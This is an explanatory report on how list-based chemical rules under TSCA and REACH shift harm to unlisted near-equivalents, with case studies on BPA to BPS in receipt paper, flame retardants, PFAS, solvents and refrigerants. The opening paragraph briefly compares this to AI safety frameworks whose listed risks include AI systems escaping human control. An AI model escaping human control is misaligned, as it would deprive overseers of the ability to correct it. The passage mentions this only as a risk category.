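# List-based chemical regulation, regrettable substitution and AI safeguards for named risks

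## How does list-based chemical regulation work, and why can it move harm?

List-based regulation attaches duties only to items listed individually, and much of the world's chemicals law works this way. When rules began to limit bisphenol A (BPA), an ingredient of hard plastics and receipt paper that interferes with hormones, many manufacturers replaced it with bisphenol S (BPS), a close chemical relative the rules did not cover. Toxicologists later found that BPS interferes with hormones too. AI developers also tie their strongest safeguards to a short list of risks, in policies they call safety frameworks. The listed risks are mainly biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, and AI systems that accelerate AI research or escape human control. These safeguards might similarly push misuse and failures into areas the lists leave out.

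Some chemical lists, such as the TSCA Inventory, the largest American list, record what companies may already sell. Others, such as the European Union's Candidate List, identify substances of concern and attach duties to them. A manufacturer looking for a substitute has to deal with both kinds, but neither gives much assurance that the substitute is safe.

### The TSCA Inventory

The United States Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976 to govern industrial chemicals; other statutes cover pesticides, drugs, cosmetics and food. The Act treats "existing" chemicals, which are on the TSCA Inventory, differently from "new" ones, which are not. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps the Inventory, which its *Now Available* (2025) defines as a list of all existing substances that companies make, process or import in the country under the Act, apart from exempt ones.

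EPA compiled the first edition of its chemical inventory by asking companies what they were already selling. It published the final reporting rule on 23 December 1977, according to its *TSCA Inventory* (2026), and about 62,000 substances went onto the list in the years that followed. They qualified because they were already in commerce, and none needed a new safety test.

A company that wants to make or import a substance missing from the Inventory must first send EPA a notice, and the agency reviews the substance. Once the company has clearance and declares that it is starting production, EPA adds the substance to the Inventory, and it becomes an existing chemical. EPA reports on these submissions periodically. *Certain new chemicals receipt and status information* (2026) covers those that passed an initial screening in January 2026 and gives the public until 6 July to comment. By the July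 2025 update, the Inventory had grown to 86,862 chemicals, and the original intake equals about 70 per cent of that total. Of the 86,862 chemicals, 42,578 were active, meaning that EPA knew they were in current use.

Congress changed the law substantially in 2016 with the Lautenberg Act. Before then, EPA had 90 days to object to a new chemical, and if it did nothing, the company could go ahead. EPA must now make a finding on the risk of each new chemical before it enters the market. The agency must also work through existing chemicals in order of priority and evaluate the high-priority ones by legal deadlines. According to J. J. Keller's *Historical notes* (2026), EPA must designate each substance on the Inventory as active or inactive, which is the source of the 42,578 figure.

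The reform set up a slow queue for evaluations rather than sending the original 62,000 back for testing. The Act requires EPA to have at least 20 evaluations under way at a time and allows about three years for each. At that minimum pace, full evaluations of just one in a hundred active substances would take more than sixty years. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond reported in its *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) that EPA was falling further behind its statutory deadlines while facing possible cuts to its resources.

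Restrictions apply to individual entries on the list. EPA's *How to Access the TSCA Inventory* explains the codes used to flag substances: R marks a proposed or final risk management rule, T a final test rule or order, and S a final "significant new use" rule, which requires companies to notify EPA before putting the substance to certain new uses. A manufacturer that gives up a substance marked R can switch to another existing substance with no code, ordinarily without EPA's permission. Congress tightened the review of new chemicals more than any other part of the law, but that review does not cover such a switch.

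### The Candidate List, authorisation and restriction

The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), dates from 2006 and requires more of companies at the outset. Anyone who makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data, and the data requirements grow with the tonnage. REACH also has a Candidate List of "substances of very high concern".

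National or EU authorities can propose a substance for the list on any of three grounds, which the campaign group CHEM Trust sets out in *How long will substances of very high concern still be allowed* (2026). The first is that it causes cancer, genetic mutations or harm to reproduction. The second is that it is persistent (it breaks down very slowly), bioaccumulative (it builds up in living things) and toxic, or that it is both very persistent and very bioaccumulative. The third is that it raises an "equivalent level of concern", which the authorities have to establish case by case.

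That third ground gives the European list some flexibility. The solvent n-hexane damages nerves, a harm the first two grounds don't cover. According to EU Chemicals Platform's *ECHA’s Member State Committee December meeting highlights* (2025), the Member State Committee of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) agreed in December 2025 to list it under the third, the first time that harm to the nervous system had counted as an equivalent concern. ECHA added n-hexane on 4 February 2026, together with bisphenol AF, another relative of BPA. The two additions brought the list to 253 entries, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ECHA adds two hazardous chemicals to list* (2026). The number of substances is higher because some entries cover groups.

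Several duties begin on the day of listing. If a finished product contains more than 0.1 per cent of the substance by weight, the supplier must tell customers how to use the product safely, and consumers have a right to ask whether a product contains the substance. Producers and importers have six months to notify ECHA, and the product can no longer carry the EU's ecolabel. Companies that supply the substance itself, or mixtures containing it, must update their safety data sheets. A separate waste law requires an entry in a public database called SCIP, which the European Commission proposed abolishing in December 2025, according to the compliance guide GHS Pictograms.

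Companies can still use the substance under these duties, but they have reasons to look for a replacement well before any ban. Compliance costs money, customers learn that something in the product is hazardous, and companies can expect stricter measures later.

A ban can follow by two routes. The first is authorisation. ECHA picks priority substances from the Candidate List and recommends them for a second list, the Authorisation List, but the Commission makes the final decision, according to ECHA's *Recommendations for inclusion in the Authorisation List*. Once a substance is on the Authorisation List and its deadline has passed, a company may use it only with the Commission's permission. The chemical hazard database Pharos describes two ways to get that permission. The company can show that it adequately controls the risk, unless the substance has no determinable safe threshold or belongs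 to the persistent and accumulating group. Otherwise, it must show that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risks and that no suitable alternative exists.

According to CHEM Trust, authorisation is meant to replace these substances with safer ones. A company must discuss the alternatives when it applies to keep using a listed substance, but if it switches to an unlisted one, it makes no application and so never has to show the Commission that its choice is safer.

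The other route is restriction, which limits or prohibits the manufacture, sale or use of a substance across the EU and does not depend on the Candidate List. ECHA's committees give opinions, the public comments, and the Commission decides together with the member states. A proposed restriction on thirteen hexavalent chromium compounds had reached the draft opinion stage in 2026, with a consultation from 17 June to 17 August, according to EU Chemicals Platform's *Public consultation opens on a proposed EU restriction of hexavalent chromium* (2026). A restriction may list substances individually, as that one does, or cover a whole class. In November 2026, ECHA backed a broad limit on the class of persistent fluorine compounds known as PFAS, according to the dpa-AFX news agency's *EU-Behörde schlägt neue Regeln für Ewigkeitschemikalien vor* (2026).

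Listing a substance under one law does not automatically change its status under another. The EU has a separate list of substances that producers may use in plastics that touch food because the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has assessed them as safe for that purpose. When EFSA compared this list with REACH's list of substances of very high concern in 2026, it found 23 substances on both. It recommended a fresh review for only one, melamine. CHEM Trust, which reported the finding, wants all 23 removed from the food plastics list. The disagreement is partly about which criteria to use. REACH lists a substance for its hazardous properties, while EFSA picked out substances that pose a direct risk to people who swallow them or that migrate into food at high rates.

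### How harm moves to an unlisted substance

Suppose a regulator restricts BPA in receipt paper. Shops still print receipts, so the paper mill still needs a chemical that makes the dye darken under heat. BPA does this through its two phenol groups, rings of carbon that each carry a slightly acidic hydroxyl group, joined by a short bridge of other atoms. BPS has the same two phenol groups but a different bridge. It is a near-equivalent, an unlisted substance that resembles the listed one in structure or use. It is also close to a drop-in replacement, which a company can use without changing the product or the manufacturing process. Redesigning the paper or giving up printed receipts would cost far more, so the mill can switch to BPS to obey the law at the lowest cost, without anyone acting in bad faith.

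The structural similarity that makes a substitute work is also a reason to suspect that it causes the same harm. If a structure that darkens dye also fits a hormone receptor, a substitute that shares that structure may well do both. European law already relies on this reasoning when it assesses hazards. REACH lets companies and regulators treat substances as one group where their similar structure makes similar properties likely, as Chirsir, Palm and colleagues explain in *Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances* (2024).

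Yet there is usually less evidence against the near-equivalent, because regulators and toxicologists spend their time on the substances already under suspicion. Chirsir and colleagues report that of 13,405 identifiable substances registered under REACH, 259, or about 2 per cent, are known to meet the criteria for chemicals that persist in the environment and travel easily through water. Because so much data is missing, the upper bound is 3,677, or roughly 28 per cent. An unlisted substance may therefore have been examined and cleared, or never examined at all, and a buyer cannot tell which from the list.

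The bisphenols also show how adding substances to a list one at a time can put closely related chemicals under different rules. Bisphenol AF joined the Candidate List in February 2026. The compliance news service ChemRadar reported that the authorities had withdrawn the proposal to list bisphenol F before the committee's December meeting, but that ECHA's register still showed the case as ongoing. Both molecules have two phenol groups, but the bridge connecting those groups differs. As long as only bisphenol AF is listed, a company that has to declare it to customers does not have to declare bisphenol F.

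For a control on one substance to move harm to another, five conditions have to hold:

1. **Demand persists.** People still want the job done that the listed substance did.
2. **A near-equivalent exists.** Some other substance can do that job about as well.
3. **Switching is cheap.** It costs less than redesigning the product, applying for an exemption or leaving the market.
4. **The near-equivalent falls outside the rule.** It carries none of the duties that now burden the listed substance, or markedly lighter ones.
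5. **It is comparably harmful.** In the amounts and uses that result, it does about as much damage as the original, or more.

The first four conditions explain why a company switches, and the fifth determines whether the switch leaves anyone worse off. Legislators hoped for substitutions that meet the first four but not the fifth. Regulators have the most direct control over the fourth, because they write the scope of the rule. The fifth is the hardest to judge in time, because it depends on exposure as well as toxicity and the evidence often comes only after years of use. A less toxic substance can do as much harm if manufacturers need more of it or if more of it escapes from the product.

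When all five hold, the result is a regrettable substitution, in which the replacement for a hazardous substance turns out to be similarly harmful, more harmful, or harmful in another way. The phrase entered the scientific literature in 2011. Some writers, including Chirsir and colleagues, limit it to drop-in replacements with similar hazardous properties and effects. That definition covers the switch from BPA to BPS but not a switch from a solvent that causes cancer to one that damages nerves. The wider sense is more useful here because a list organised by type of harm can steer users towards a different type. In either sense, a substitution is judged regrettable in hindsight, and a bad result does not prove that the people who chose the substitute were careless with what they knew.

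Harm outside a list can be related to the list through omission, diversion of effort or displacement, but only displacement moves harm. Omission means that a harm occurs outside the list, whether or not the list contributed to it. For example, n-hexane was damaging workers' nerves long before the EU listed it, and would have done so without the Candidate List. Diversion of effort means that work on listed risks takes staff, testing or attention away from unlisted ones. This would happen at EPA if toxicologists put off looking at other chemicals to meet the deadlines for high-priority ones. The backlog that Beveridge & Diamond describe makes this plausible but does not show that it has happened. Displacement means that a control on one kind of harm increases harm of another kind, in another place or by another method, as when a paper mill buys BPS because the law limits BPA and people who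 handle receipts absorb more BPS as a result. Displacement is much harder to establish than omission, which requires only a harm that the list does not cover. The unlisted harm has to rise after the control, and there has to be good reason to think that it would have risen less without it.

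## What happened when bisphenol A was replaced?

ECHA surveyed the European market for receipt paper every year as a legal limit on BPA approached. These surveys are an unusually detailed record of a substitution, and they help show how much of the move to BPS came from the law and how much would have happened anyway.

### What BPA does, and why it caused concern

In food packaging, manufacturers use BPA mainly to make epoxy resins, which coat food cans, jar lids and large storage tanks, according to *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/3190* (2024). They also use it to make polycarbonate, the hard plastic of many reusable bottles and food containers. Most of the BPA becomes part of the resin or plastic, but some passes into food, and heat, wear and long use increase the amount.

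Thermal paper, used for till receipts, parcel labels and many tickets, needs a "developer", an acidic ingredient that, when heated, gives the dye a proton and so darkens it (Müller, Enge and Simat, *Problematic substances in consumer's hands*, 2025). BPA was the usual developer for years. It is not bound into a polymer, so it rubs off on the skin, and recycling can carry it into other paper and from there into food.

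The main worry about BPA was that it imitates oestrogen. Some toxicologists called it a weak oestrogen because it usually activates receptors in the cell nucleus far less strongly than oestradiol, the body's main oestrogen. But Rochester and Bolden (2015), in *Bisphenol S and F*, cite experiments in which BPA matched or exceeded oestradiol in triggering faster responses that do not depend on the nucleus. The body clears half a dose of BPA in about six hours, yet researchers find it in almost everyone they test, which implies constant exposure.

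BPA now raises concern for its effects on the immune system as well as on hormones. In 2023 EFSA cut the tolerable daily intake by a factor of 20,000, to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, mainly because of the immune effects. EFSA had earlier estimated that people of all ages were taking in 100 to 1,000 times that much from their diet.

### Baby bottles and "BPA-free" labels

Governments first restricted BPA in baby bottles. The EU banned it in polycarbonate feeding bottles in 2011 and extended the ban to drinking cups and bottles for young children in 2018. Bottle makers could comply by switching to polypropylene, which contains no bisphenol, so these bans did not directly cause a switch to BPS.

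Consumer pressure had a much wider effect. Morales-Grahl, Hilz and Gore (2024) write in *Regrettable Substitutes and the Brain* that "BPA-free" labels became almost universal. They call the label deceptive because it does not disclose what replaced the BPA. Rochester and Bolden also attribute the early shift away from BPA to consumer concern. Paper makers used BPS in paper they sold as BPA-free, and manufacturers used BPF in lacquers, pipe linings, dental sealants and food packaging.

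Both substitutes were soon turning up in people. Rochester and Bolden cite urine samples from 100 American adults with no exposure at work:

| Substance | Share of samples containing it | Highest concentration (nanograms per millilitre) |
|---|---|---|
| BPA | 95% | 37.7 |
| BPS | 78% | 12.3 |
| BPF | 55% | 212 |

Consumer pressure explains the BPS and BPF that adults excrete better than regulation does, since bans on BPA in baby bottles would hardly affect adults and the EU limit on BPA in receipts was still years away. But this explanation is incomplete. BPS is also used in cleaning products and electroplating, and BPF in industrial floors and tank linings, so some of this exposure may have nothing to do with replacing BPA.

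Morales-Grahl and colleagues report that, over time, researchers are detecting BPA less often in people and BPS and BPF more often. This pattern is consistent with substitution, but it does not show which products or rules were responsible.

### The EU limit on receipts

The evidence that regulation caused the replacement of BPA is much stronger for thermal paper. France proposed a restriction in 2014 after identifying a risk to workers, chiefly cashiers. The Commission adopted it in December 2016, and from 2 January 2020 no thermal paper sold in the EU could contain 0.02 per cent or more BPA by weight. Developers usually make up 1 to 1.5 per cent of the paper, so the limit effectively banned BPA as a developer. Umweltbundesamt, the German environment agency, pointed out that no similar ban covered the substitutes.

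The Commission asked ECHA to monitor what paper makers did next. The most reliable figures come from members of the European Thermal Paper Association, who supply about 65 per cent of the market. According to ECHA's *The use of bisphenol A and its alternatives in thermal paper* (2020), they sold 208,000 tonnes of BPA paper in 2014 and 184,000 tonnes in 2018. In 2019, the last year before the limit, their sales of BPA paper fell to 78,000 tonnes, while their sales of BPS paper rose from 52,000 to 131,000 tonnes. That increase equals three-quarters of the fall in BPA paper, and a smaller total market accounts for most of the rest.

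Across the whole EU market, BPS overtook BPA in 2019 as the most common developer. ECHA projected that BPS would reach 61 per cent by 2022, assuming that three-quarters of the remaining BPA paper would switch to it. The trade association considered this likely because BPS was cheap and available. The market totals are also less certain than the members' own figures, because ECHA had to assume which developers were in most of the imported paper. About four-fifths of its 2014 total for BPS paper is based on such assumptions.

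The timing suggests the law caused most of the switch. Consumers had worried about BPA for years, but European paper makers kept using it in large amounts until the deadline was close. In ECHA's *Market Survey* (2018), three Chinese manufacturers reported that they used only BPA and would change to BPS once the restriction applied. A dye shortage had raised the price of thermal paper, but that would not explain why companies replaced one developer with another.

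Müller and colleagues checked what reached customers by analysing about 100 thermal papers a year, mostly from Germany. Switzerland provides a comparison because it banned both BPA and BPS in thermal paper from 2020. The Swiss public health office (Bundesamt für Gesundheit) tested papers before and after the ban and published the results in *Wirksamkeit des 2020 eingeführten Verbots von BPA und BPS in Thermopapier* (2023). Both groups also tested for Pergafast 201, a developer that is not a bisphenol.

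| Market and source | Year | BPA | BPS | Pergafast 201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, by tonnage (ECHA) | 2014 | 58% | 15% | not given separately |
| | 2018 | 48% | 21% | not given separately |
| | 2019 | 29% | 39% | not given separately |
| Germany, by sample (Müller and colleagues) | 2019 | 32% | 12% | 50% |
| | 2020 | 8% | 38% | 44% |
| | 2021 | 4% | 32% | 56% |
| | 2024 | 0% | 48% | 27% |
| Switzerland, by sample (Bundesamt für Gesundheit) | 2014 | 82% | 3% | 8% |
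| | 2019 | 49% | 15% | 31% |
| | 2021 | 11% | 19% | 60% |

In Germany, the share of samples with BPS tripled in the year the limit took effect. In Switzerland, most papers came to use a developer outside the bisphenol family, but BPS also became more common after the ban. All the large retail chains had switched to other developers, but small shops, hotels and restaurants often had not. The health office suggests that these businesses were still using up old stock after the pandemic, or buying from EU suppliers who could legally sell BPS paper.

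The health office contrasts Switzerland with the EU, where it believes most thermal paper contains BPS. The German samples only partly support this. In 2021 Pergafast 201 was nearly as common in Germany as in Switzerland, although German shops were free to use BPS. The German market moved towards BPS later. The Swiss ban probably limited the use of BPS, but by 2021 the difference between the two countries was modest.

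The Swiss authorities consider Pergafast 201 less hazardous than either bisphenol, but the EU classifies it as toxic to aquatic life with long-lasting effects. According to ECHA's 2020 survey, Belgium was due to evaluate it as a possible hormone disruptor.

### How the substitutes compare with BPA in the laboratory

Rochester and Bolden searched for all research on the biological effects of BPS and BPF up to June 2014. They found 1,370 studies, and 32 met their criteria. Of these, 25 used only cells or other laboratory preparations (in vitro), and 7 used live animals.

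Seventeen of the studies tested BPS or BPF alongside BPA in the same assay, so Rochester and Bolden could divide the substitute's potency by that of BPA. A ratio of 1 means equal potency. For oestrogenic activity, the mean ratio was 0.32 for BPS (range 0.01 to 0.90) and 1.07 for BPF (range 0.10 to 4.83).

They concluded that both substitutes are as hormonally active as BPA. That overstates the oestrogen results for BPS, since none of the 18 reached the level of BPA and the median was only about 0.2 times BPA's potency. The mean for BPF also depends heavily on three high results out of 17, and its median was 0.64. Still, both chemicals are far from inactive at these potencies.

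In a typical assay of this kind, researchers use human cells or yeast with an oestrogen receptor and a gene that makes them glow when a chemical activates the receptor. They raise the chemical's concentration in steps to find how much is needed to produce a response. Another common method measures how much breast-cancer cells multiply when exposed to the chemical. Results vary widely between laboratories. Using the second method, one group found BPS to be 0.90 times as potent as BPA, while another found it to be 0.03 times as potent.

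These experiments can show that a chemical activates a receptor, and roughly how strongly, but not how much of it a person absorbs, how quickly the liver breaks it down or whether the response leads to disease. Rochester and Bolden acknowledge that a chemical with half the potency of BPA in cells might not have half the effect in the body. When they wrote, nobody had studied how the body processes BPS.

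Comparing substitutes with BPA can also miss effects that BPA does not have. In one reviewed study, BPS and BPF raised levels of the sex hormone progesterone, but BPA did not. Two others found that BPS was at least as potent as oestradiol at receptors on the cell membrane. Judging BPS only by its weak effect on the nuclear receptor would therefore understate its effects.

The animal studies in the review found the activity in living animals as well as in cells. Both substitutes made the uterus grow in young rats, a standard sign of oestrogenic action. However, the lowest dose of BPS in that experiment was 20 milligrams per kilogram a day, by injection, which is 5,000 times the daily intake of BPA that EFSA considered tolerable in 2015. Zebrafish responded to much lower concentrations of BPS. After three weeks of exposure, they laid fewer eggs and more of their embryos were malformed. Some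 effects in that study appeared at half a microgram per litre of water.

### Newer evidence from animals and people

Morales-Grahl and colleagues reviewed later research on early exposure and brain development. In zebrafish, most of the bisphenols they covered made embryos and larvae move less, and several disrupted the growth of nerve cells. Where researchers compared the substances directly, bisphenol AF (BPAF) had the most severe effects on movement, BPF was about as harmful as BPA, and BPS was the least harmful. Results for BPS were mixed on movement, and some experiments linked it to poorer learning and memory.

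The ranking compares toxicity to fish in a tank at equal exposure, but people are exposed to these chemicals in different amounts. BPS is in the receipts they handle, while industry uses BPAF to control chemical reactions in making polymers, according to *Europe*, a notice from the testing company TÜV Rheinland. The bisphenol most toxic to fish may therefore do less damage in practice than a weaker one that millions of people touch every day.

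Exposure probably also continues through everyday products. Food Packaging Forum's *Swiss children's products release bisphenols under normal use* describes a November 2025 study of 162 items on the Swiss market, including toys and feeding accessories. Camille Rime and colleagues found that such products commonly release bisphenols when children use them normally.

Evidence of harm in people is much weaker. Researchers cannot deliberately expose pregnant women or children, so they usually measure bisphenols in urine or blood and look for links with health or behaviour. Families with higher exposure may also differ in diet, income or smoking, and researchers can only partly adjust for these differences. Bisphenols also leave the body within hours, so one urine sample mostly reflects what a person ate or touched that day and may be a poor guide to exposure over a whole pregnancy.

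In *Neuroendocrine Disruption of Reproduction by Bisphenols and Phthalates*, Gherman Lencu, Gerdanovics and colleagues (2026) searched the research up to June 2026. They consider it biologically plausible that bisphenols damage human reproduction, but they found the evidence too inconsistent to establish cause. The effects of the substitutes remain considerably less well understood than those of BPA, so it is hard to show either that BPS has harmed people or that it is safer than BPA.

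### How regulators followed the substitutes

ECHA put BPA on the Candidate List in 2017. It added bisphenol B, a close relative, on 8 July 2021, according to *Eight new substances considered as SVHCs*, a notice from Ineris, the French institute for industrial risks. Intertek's *EU REACH* noted that no company had registered bisphenol B under REACH at that point. ECHA therefore acted before the substance had a sizeable European market.

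The EU was much slower to list BPS, which it added on 17 January 2023 because of harm to reproduction and hormones, Ineris reported. European authorities had marked BPS for closer evaluation in 2014 as a suspected hormone disruptor. Belgium then asked manufacturers for more tests, and in 2019 it proposed classifying BPS as toxic to reproduction. By the end of that year, BPS was the leading developer in European receipts. It remained in use after it was listed, and nearly half the German samples contained it in 2024. BPAF was added to the list in February 2026 because it is toxic to reproduction.

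The European Commission tried to address BPA and related bisphenols together in its new rules for food packaging. Its December 2024 regulation bans BPA in food-contact plastics, coatings, printing inks, adhesives, rubbers, silicones and ion-exchange resins. The Commission acknowledged that companies would look for replacements and that other bisphenols, such as BPS, might carry similar risks.

The regulation defines bisphenols by their shared structure, but its ban on substitutes covers only bisphenols and their derivatives that the EU has formally classified in its top hazard categories for cancer, genetic mutations, reproductive harm or hormone disruption. The ban covers BPS, which has such a classification, but not an unclassified bisphenol, however closely it resembles BPA.

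The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/3190* (2024) also lets companies that already use BPS or another classified bisphenol continue a specific existing use while the Commission considers their application for authorisation. To qualify, they must apply within nine months of a date set in the regulation.

The main transition period for the EU's BPA ban ended on 20 July 2026. Companies can no longer put most new BPA-based food packaging and equipment on the EU market, according to Food Packaging Forum's *EU BPA ban reaches main transition deadline*. They may fill and seal single-use containers already on the market for another year, and shops can sell the packaged food until stocks run out. Reusable articles already on the market can stay there until 20 July 2027, a date the European Commission (2026) added in a correction to the original rules.

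Some products have later deadlines. Packaging for certain preserved fruit, vegetables and fish, and metal packaging with BPA only in its outer coating, can enter the market until January 2028. Reusable parts of professional food-processing equipment can also enter the market until then, and can remain on it until January 2029. There is no end date for BPA in coatings on containers that hold more than 1,000 litres or in polysulfone membranes that filter food, but no detectable BPA may pass into the food.

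### How far "regrettable" is justified

The switch from BPA to BPS in receipts can be called regrettable because the two substances have the same kinds of hazard. The EU now classifies BPS as toxic to reproduction in the same category as BPA, and both are on the Candidate List for disrupting hormones. Paper makers also did not use much less BPS. Müller and colleagues found a median of 9.4 milligrams of it per gram of paper, which is close to the usual amount for any developer. The EU limit reduced the use of BPA, but it also shifted cashiers' and customers' exposure towards BPS.

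It is less clear that replacing BPA made anyone's health worse. BPS was a weaker oestrogen than BPA in every direct comparison that Rochester and Bolden collected, and it was the least harmful of the main substitutes in several zebrafish experiments. The overall harm from the switch also depends on how far exposure to BPA fell and how much BPS people absorb. The evidence for similar hazard is much stronger than the evidence for greater harm.

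The substitutes should also be judged separately. BPF is closer to BPA in potency, but it is not yet on the Candidate List, and no comparable market data link its spread to a particular rule. BPAF appears more toxic to fish than BPA, but its known industrial uses do not make it an obvious replacement in receipts or food containers. The move to Pergafast 201 may turn out to be an improvement.

Regulators had named BPS as a suspected hormone disruptor two years before the Commission adopted a limit that covered only BPA. By 2018, manufacturers were openly planning to switch to BPS. The Swiss authorities, by contrast, included BPS in their ban from the start.

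## How often do substitutions go wrong, and does the ban still help?

Nobody knows what share of chemical substitutions go wrong. Researchers have documented many failures, but calculating a failure rate also requires a count of all substitutions, which regulators rarely collect. ECHA's yearly surveys of receipt paper are an exception, but they cover only one use of one substance.

Most of the literature relies on examples. *Preventing regrettable substitution through regulatory frameworks* (Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues, 2026) gives five, one each for bisphenols, flame retardants and PFAS, and two for solvents. The research consisted of 31 interviews, held between November 2024 and March 2025, and a review of European and international rules. The interviewees came mainly from industry, government, consultancies and universities, and some of them recommended other interviewees. Dosunmu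 and colleagues state that such a sample cannot support statistical generalisation, and they do not estimate how often substitutions go wrong.

Lists of examples can also be unreliable in their details. Dosunmu and colleagues name the flame retardant TDBPP as a replacement for a family of chemicals called PBDEs. But American regulators banned TDBPP from children's sleepwear in 1977, decades before governments acted on PBDEs, which makes it an odd example of a replacement.

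Even if every entry were correct, a list of failed substitutions would not show how often substitution fails, and it is hard to say whether it would make substitution look worse or better than it is. Successes go unrecorded because no doctor writes a case report when a factory changes to a water-based cleaner and nobody falls ill. Failures also go unrecorded when nobody has looked for them. Under REACH, a substance sold at 1 to 10 tonnes a year may have no data on long-term toxicity or on harm to a developing foetus. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warned in 2024 that when a hazardous chemical leaves the market quickly, a poorly understood one may take its place.

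A better approach is to test every substitute in a fixed set. Vanessa Srebny and colleagues at the Helmholtz Centre for Environmental Research in Leipzig did this in August 2025 with BPA and 26 alternatives, using tests on single cells and similar methods. According to Food Packaging Forum, they concluded that many of the alternatives were regrettable. This design can show what share of the tested substitutes look regrettable in the laboratory, but it doesn't account for how widely each is used, so a substitute that nobody buys counts as much as one found in half of all receipts.

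### Flame retardants

PBDEs are brominated flame retardants that manufacturers added to furniture, plastics and textiles. Worldwide output of decaBDE, the most heavily brominated commercial PBDE product, was about 66,000 tonnes in 2002. Governments added two other PBDE products to the Stockholm Convention, the global treaty on persistent pollutants, in 2009 and added decaBDE in 2017.

One of decaBDE's main replacements was decabromodiphenyl ethane, or DBDPE. Both molecules have two carbon rings with five bromine atoms on each, linked by an oxygen atom in decaBDE and by two carbon atoms in DBDPE. The EU put decaBDE on the Candidate List in December 2012. It added DBDPE almost thirteen years later, on 5 November 2025 (SATRA, *New substances added to REACH Candidate List*, 2026).

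Regulators listed DBDPE because it is very persistent and very bioaccumulative, which was also part of the reason they listed decaBDE. Listing a chemical on this basis doesn't require proof of toxicity, so the listing establishes that the two chemicals share a hazard, but not how much damage DBDPE has done. Manufacturers had been selling DBDPE since the early 1990s, before the bans, and some of its growth would probably have happened without the bans.

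Other companies moved to flame retardants based on phosphorus. *Project TENDR* (Bennett, Bellinger and colleagues, 2016), a joint statement by scientists, doctors and children's health advocates, describes the replacements used after the US government and manufacturers agreed to end PBDE production. Many resembled known nerve poisons in structure, yet nobody had adequately assessed their effects on the developing brain. The UN Environment Programme's page *Flame Retardants* calls the history of these products "a succession of regrettable substitutions".

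The controls nevertheless reduced exposure to the chemicals they named. About a decade after California banned certain PBDEs, researchers found 39 per cent less PBDE in breast milk in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Chemistry World's *All Flame retardants articles*. That is a substantial fall, given that PBDEs remain in old sofas for years. But a full account would also need the levels of the chemicals that replaced them.

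### PFOS, PFOA and shorter molecules

PFOS and PFOA belong to the PFAS, a class of more than 9,000 compounds built around carbon and fluorine. Manufacturers used them because they repel water, grease and stains. Both have long fluorinated chains, and compounds with longer chains are generally more toxic and build up more along the food chain. The Stockholm Convention brought PFOS under global control in 2009 and PFOA in 2019, although major producers had already begun to phase them out.

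PFHxS, one of the successors that Dosunmu and colleagues name, has a slightly shorter chain than PFOS. It came under the same treaty in 2022, thirteen years after PFOS. Producers also turned to molecules with no more than four fluorinated carbons in a row, including GenX, which replaced PFOA in making non-stick polymers. Morales-Grahl and colleagues report that these replacements may be no safer. The EU declared GenX a substance of very high concern in 2019 and PFBS, another short-chain compound, in 2020.

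Switching to the shorter molecules changes where people are exposed to the chemical, and somewhat less is known about its effects. Chirsir and colleagues explain that substances that accumulate in living things tend to show up first in food, wildlife and people, while persistent, mobile substances show up first in water. Mobile substances bind poorly to soil, and many pass through the activated carbon filters at treatment plants. A company that replaces a long-chain compound with a short-chain one may therefore put less into the food chain and more into drinking water, which a comparison of the two molecules' toxicity would not reveal.

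The bans also take time to help. Morales-Grahl and colleagues note that concentrations of long-chain PFAS in living organisms are still rising, partly because melting ice releases old deposits. Because the chemicals already in the environment do not break down, concentrations can rise after a ban even if the ban is working.

### Solvents and damaged nerves

American rules meant to reduce pollution pushed makers of brake cleaner to give up chlorinated solvents, chiefly methylene chloride. One replacement was n-hexane. *Substitution of Chemicals*, guidance from Canada's national centre for workplace safety (CCOHS), recounts that doctors then began to report nerve damage in mechanics who used the new sprays. After the first case in California, around 2000, state health officials studied a large car dealership and surveyed neurologists, and soon found two more cases.

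The body turns n-hexane into a compound that attacks long nerve fibres, so the first symptoms are usually numbness and weakness in the hands and feet. Toxicologists already knew this when the solvent went into brake cleaner, but nobody checked the hazard against the way mechanics use a spray can, so more testing would not have prevented the switch. The EU listed n-hexane for nerve damage in February 2026, about 25 years after the Californian cases. SATRA notes that manufacturers still use it in adhesives for shoes and furniture.

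A second replacement for the chlorinated solvents, 1-bromopropane, became popular in the late 1990s as a drop-in substitute for methylene chloride and trichloroethylene, both known or suspected causes of cancer. According to *Alternatives Assessment Frameworks*, a paper on research needs in choosing safer chemicals, reports of severe nerve damage in workers followed within months. US government toxicologists later concluded that 1-bromopropane probably also causes cancer.

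Cleaning solvents have produced so many regrettable substitutions that a rule of thumb has emerged. *No Need for Regret* (Thomas and Marshall, 2026) advises manufacturers that replacing one halogenated solvent (one containing chlorine, bromine or fluorine) with another will probably prove regrettable. Thomas and Marshall work at the Toxics Use Reduction Institute in Massachusetts, which helps companies find alternatives. Their rule would have flagged 1-bromopropane, which contains bromine, but not n-hexane, which contains no halogen. In California, researchers and businesses eventually developed water-based brake cleaners.

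### Refrigerants

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the standard refrigerants and spray propellants until chemists found that they destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Governments agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Industry turned first to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which contain hydrogen and therefore mostly break down before they reach the ozone layer. HCFCs still carry some chlorine there, so in 1992 governments agreed to phase them out too. Industry then turned to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and leave ozone essentially intact. But HFCs trap heat, and in 2016 the Kigali Amendment to the protocol set limits on them.

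The protocol's annexes give each substance a score for ozone depletion and another for warming over a century, which makes this sequence easier to assess than the others. The figures below are for a widely used member of each family, per kilogram released:

| Refrigerant | Ozone depletion (CFC-11 = 1) | Warming (carbon dioxide = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1 | 10,900 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,810 |
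| HFC-134a | 0 | 1,430 |

CFCs both damaged the ozone layer and warmed the climate, although people often describe the switch to HFCs as exchanging the first problem for the second. A kilogram of HFC-134a does no ozone damage and causes about 13 per cent as much warming as a kilogram of CFC-12. The ozone layer has begun to recover.

### A substitution that went well

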